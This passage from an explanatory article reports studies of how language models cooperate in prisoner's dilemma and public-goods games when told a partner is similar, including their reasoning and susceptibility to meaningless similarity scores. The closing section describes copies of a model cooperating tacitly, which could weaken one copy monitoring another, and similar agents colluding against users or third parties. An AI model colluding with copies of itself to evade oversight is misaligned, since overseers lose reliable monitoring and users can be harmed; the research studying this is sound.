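| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
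| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70 percent when the stated similarity was 80 percent, then fell to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Chose largely at random, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

The six models that went from never cooperating to always cooperating all reached full cooperation at a stated similarity between 60 and 80 percent. Kundu and colleagues chose the newer models partly to keep costs down, and several of these are small versions, so the strongest models may behave differently.

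The researchers also had another model check the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification, including superrationality. Superrationality became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of the reasoning. Models regularly mentioned maximizing their own payoff and rarely mentioned the players' combined payoff. They therefore seem unlikely to have cooperated out of affection or concern for the partner, which could explain why human twins cooperate. However, a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice.

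Models that calculated expected payoffs usually assumed that the partner would copy them with the stated probability, s, and would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50 percent. Similarity equilibrium formalizes this kind of reasoning. A few responses assumed that a partner who did not copy the model would do the opposite. Defecting is then worth 3 − 2s, which raises the threshold to 75 percent. In one response, with s at 80 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, and cooperated.

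The two options are worth the same at 50 percent on the usual assumption. Kimi K2.6 cooperated in one response. In another, it defected because defection was safer if the stated figure was slightly wrong.

GPT 5.4 mini defected even when the stated similarity was 100 percent. In one response it argued that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and concluded that since both players reason the same way, both will defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar argument at 100 percent. Defenders of dominance had answered Davis and Hofstadter in the same way.

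### Changes to the game and the wording

If the models are weighing expected payoffs, their behavior should change with the payoffs in predictable ways. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 does not change the threshold for cooperating, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. Raising the benefit a player gets from the other's cooperation lowers the threshold. When Kundu and colleagues raised this benefit, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost always at stated similarities of only 10 to 30 percent. With more reasoning effort, Gemini also switched more sharply, at about the calculated threshold of 50 percent.

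The models followed the theory less well in a game with three players. Each player could keep one point or put it into a common fund, which grew by half and was then divided equally. A player who contributes gets back half of her point and loses the other half, but she gains half a point from each other player who contributes. If each of the other two copies her with probability b, contributing changes her expected payoff by b − 1/2, so the threshold is 50 percent, as in the two-player game. Claude never cooperated, and DeepSeek and Gemma never did so more than 42 percent of the time. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60 percent or more. Kundu and colleagues suggest that models respond to the low chance that both partners will match them, which is one in four at 50 percent similarity. But this is not a good reason to defect, because a match from only one partner also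 adds to the player's payoff.

Wording also affected the models' answers when it should not have. An early version of the prompt told the model only that it was similar to its opponent by some percentage. The model sometimes took this to mean a similarity of style or values, sometimes a correlation between answers, and sometimes a chance that both players were drawing from the same distribution of answers. The final prompt removed most of this ambiguity. But when the researchers replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the percentages, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the stated difference was zero. The answers from Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini hardly changed.

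### Scores with nothing behind them

The percentages in the main experiment did not come from any comparison between the players. Kundu and colleagues next told the models that the score came from a particular set of test questions. They used ten sources, including expert-level exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test and DTBench. Two of the ten, sequences of random die rolls and random coin tosses, were deliberately useless.

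The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded to a score based on random numbers much as they did to any other. Claude stopped defecting at the highest percentages and cooperated at high rates from 60 percent upwards, so naming a source changed its behavior more than the source's relevance did. DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as meaningless, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when such a score reached 100 percent. In the original experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

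An evidential reasoner should ignore a meaningless score, so this cooperation is not a correct application of EDT. People make comparable mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

The researchers also computed real similarity scores for pairs of models, based on how often their answers agreed, and then had the models play each other. Each player would have earned 2 points if both had fully cooperated and 1 point if both had fully defected.

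| Source of the score | Average points per player |
|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 |

Models cooperated less with partners that agreed with them about Newcomb-like problems than with partners that shared their personality type, even though agreement should be better evidence of a partner's choice. When models judged similarity themselves by reading a partner's answers and reasoning, they usually found the partner very similar, even on the exam questions, where their answers often differed. Such judgments are risky for the model making them. GPT 5.4 mini, for example, defected whatever similarity score it received, so any partner that cooperated because of a high score would have earned nothing.

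### Shared reasoning, identity and history

A model that cooperates with a copy of itself might be responding to the shared identity and not to the shared reasoning. Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the two in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves, as they should under the symmetry argument. But the study also found that the same instruction to be "rational" shifted the behaviour of different model families in opposite directions. The models may have learned different meanings of the word, which would not be surprising, since theorists have long disagreed about it.

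In practice, an agent may have to infer how similar its partner is. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. Kundu and colleagues explain that these agents can draw on past interactions when they make their final decision. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents that plan optimally settle consistently into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. In their explanation, which builds on the theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent is uncertain about its own decision procedure as well as its partner's. If the partner has behaved as the agent would, the agent treats its own inclination to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

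This differs from the consistent defection that Tewolde and colleagues found, but their models had no history to learn from. A history can also encourage cooperation for other reasons. A model may reward a partner for cooperating earlier, or simply continue a pattern in the record.

### Effects on other people

Cooperation between copies of a model benefits the copies, but not necessarily anyone else. Anthropic measures its models' views on decision theory partly because a company may use one copy to monitor another. Copies that favor EDT might cooperate with each other without communicating, which could make them worse monitors. The same disposition might make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them.

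Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against their users or third parties, and that agents that think alike may all fail at once, for example in financial markets. Their results with random numbers also suggest that someone could manipulate an agent into cooperating by giving it a made-up similarity score, so they advise against using scores that nobody can verify.
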